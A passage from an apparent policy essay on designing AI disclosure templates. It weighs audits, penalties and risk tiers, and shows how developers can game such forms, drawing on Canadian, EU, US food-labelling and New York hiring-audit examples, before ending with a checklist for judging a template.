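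Publishing the answers lets rivals, lawyers and journalists use them, but gives developers a reason to be vague. Confidential answers may be more candid, though they achieve little if the regulator doesn't act on them. A template can make test results and fixes public while keeping trade secrets confidential. Bitar and colleagues suggested something similar for the expert reviews in Canada, which may cover secret code. Canada's directive now lets departments publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review.

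Self-reporting is cheap and puts the questions to people who can fix the model, but audits, which cost more, can catch false answers. Outsiders can test a released toxicity classifier themselves, so auditors should focus on what outsiders can't check, such as data workers' pay, an example from Shen and colleagues.

A regulator can save money by auditing only a random sample of forms, but the penalty for a false answer then has to be larger because developers are less likely to be caught. If a false answer saves a developer $50,000 and auditors check 5 percent of forms, the penalty has to exceed $1 million ($50,000 ÷ 0.05) to deter it, even if auditors catch every false answer on the forms they check.

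A single form for all systems is simple, but it requires as much detail about a spelling checker as about a medical model, and the spelling checker's developer will probably write boilerplate. Scaling the requirements to risk with several forms avoids this, but it gives developers a reason to understate the risk, especially when a system is near the threshold for a more demanding form.

### How a template can backfire

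**Declaring a problem can be easier than preventing it.** In January 2023, a US law began requiring food labels to declare sesame as a major allergen. Bakeries that used sesame in some products had to clean shared equipment carefully to keep it out of the others. Some bakeries instead added a little sesame flour to products that had never contained it and listed it on the label. This was legal, but people with sesame allergies could no longer eat those foods.

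An AI developer could declare that its training data "contains personal information" and then stop trying to remove it. The remedy is a template that requires developers to report how much there is and keep it below a set limit. US water reports print each contaminant's level next to a legal limit. New York requires hiring audits to report a number but sets no limit.

**A duty to report only known risks rewards developers for not testing.** Suppose a bias test costs $20,000 and has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault. Disclosing the fault would cost $500,000 in lost sales, while fixing it would cost $100,000. A developer who found the fault would fix it, so the expected cost of testing is:

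$20,000 + 0.30 × $100,000 = $50,000

A developer who skips the test loses nothing and can truthfully write "no known issues". If skipping it cost more than $50,000, perhaps because a platform refused to list untested models, the developer would do better to test the model and fix any fault. Even without that penalty, some developers will test because they fear a later scandal.

The Canadian assessment has a version of this problem. Its instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This sensibly gives them no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but it also makes a system look safer when they can't answer a question about risk. A system with a true raw score of 90 would score 84, or 49.7 percent, if the department didn't know the answers to risk questions worth 6 points. That would put it at Level II, the same level that the second system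 in the example reached by adding safeguards.

The remedy is to score "unknown" as the worst answer to a risk question. Canada does something like this in places. For example, the pay assistant got a risk point because the department had not verified that its use of personal information matched existing privacy assessments. New York has tried a more direct remedy, requiring a test, but employers can avoid it by deciding the law doesn't cover their tool.

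**Long forms are hardest on small developers.** A 40-hour form takes a solo developer a week but is little work for a large company. The European AI Forum (2026), a trade group with an interest in lighter rules, argues that EU data and AI rules create compliance problems for startups that are disproportionate to the risks, but some of the best summaries under the EU template came from small teams. Still, a platform could reduce the burden by supplying the test and filling in technical details automatically.

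Regulators already require less of some developers. The EU template lets small companies list fewer websites, and Canada sets fewer requirements for low-risk systems. One Level I system, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, needed no expert review or public notice. It is unclear how much time these concessions save.

**Developers can use language models to pass checks for length and completeness.** Toma and colleagues used language models to generate model cards that were very close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. A check for length would miss the errors in them, which were mostly speculation or citations that didn't support the text. A regulator that rewards long, complete answers will get them whether or not anyone has examined the model.

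A better check is to require the test's output and rerun the test on a random sample of models. Food regulators have long sampled products to check their labels, but no AI platform seems to do this routinely for model cards. Rerunning tests would work only for testable claims, so auditors would still have to check claims about training data.

### A checklist for judging a template

Before adopting a template, a platform or regulator should be able to answer these questions:

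1. Does each important field name a harm and require a result that someone else can reproduce?
2. Can a developer get a better score without improving the model?
3. Does "unknown" or "not tested" cost the developer more than running the test and fixing what it finds?
4. Does a developer who reports a problem have to say what changed, or why nothing did?
5. Will developers see the questions while they can still change the model, and will anyone keep their first answers?
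6. Who will read the answers, and what can those readers do about a bad one?
7. How often will someone check the answers, and does the penalty outweigh the gain from a false one?
8. Can outsiders tell which models need a form, so that they notice when one is missing?
9. Who will test the models before the template takes effect, so that researchers can later tell whether it worked?
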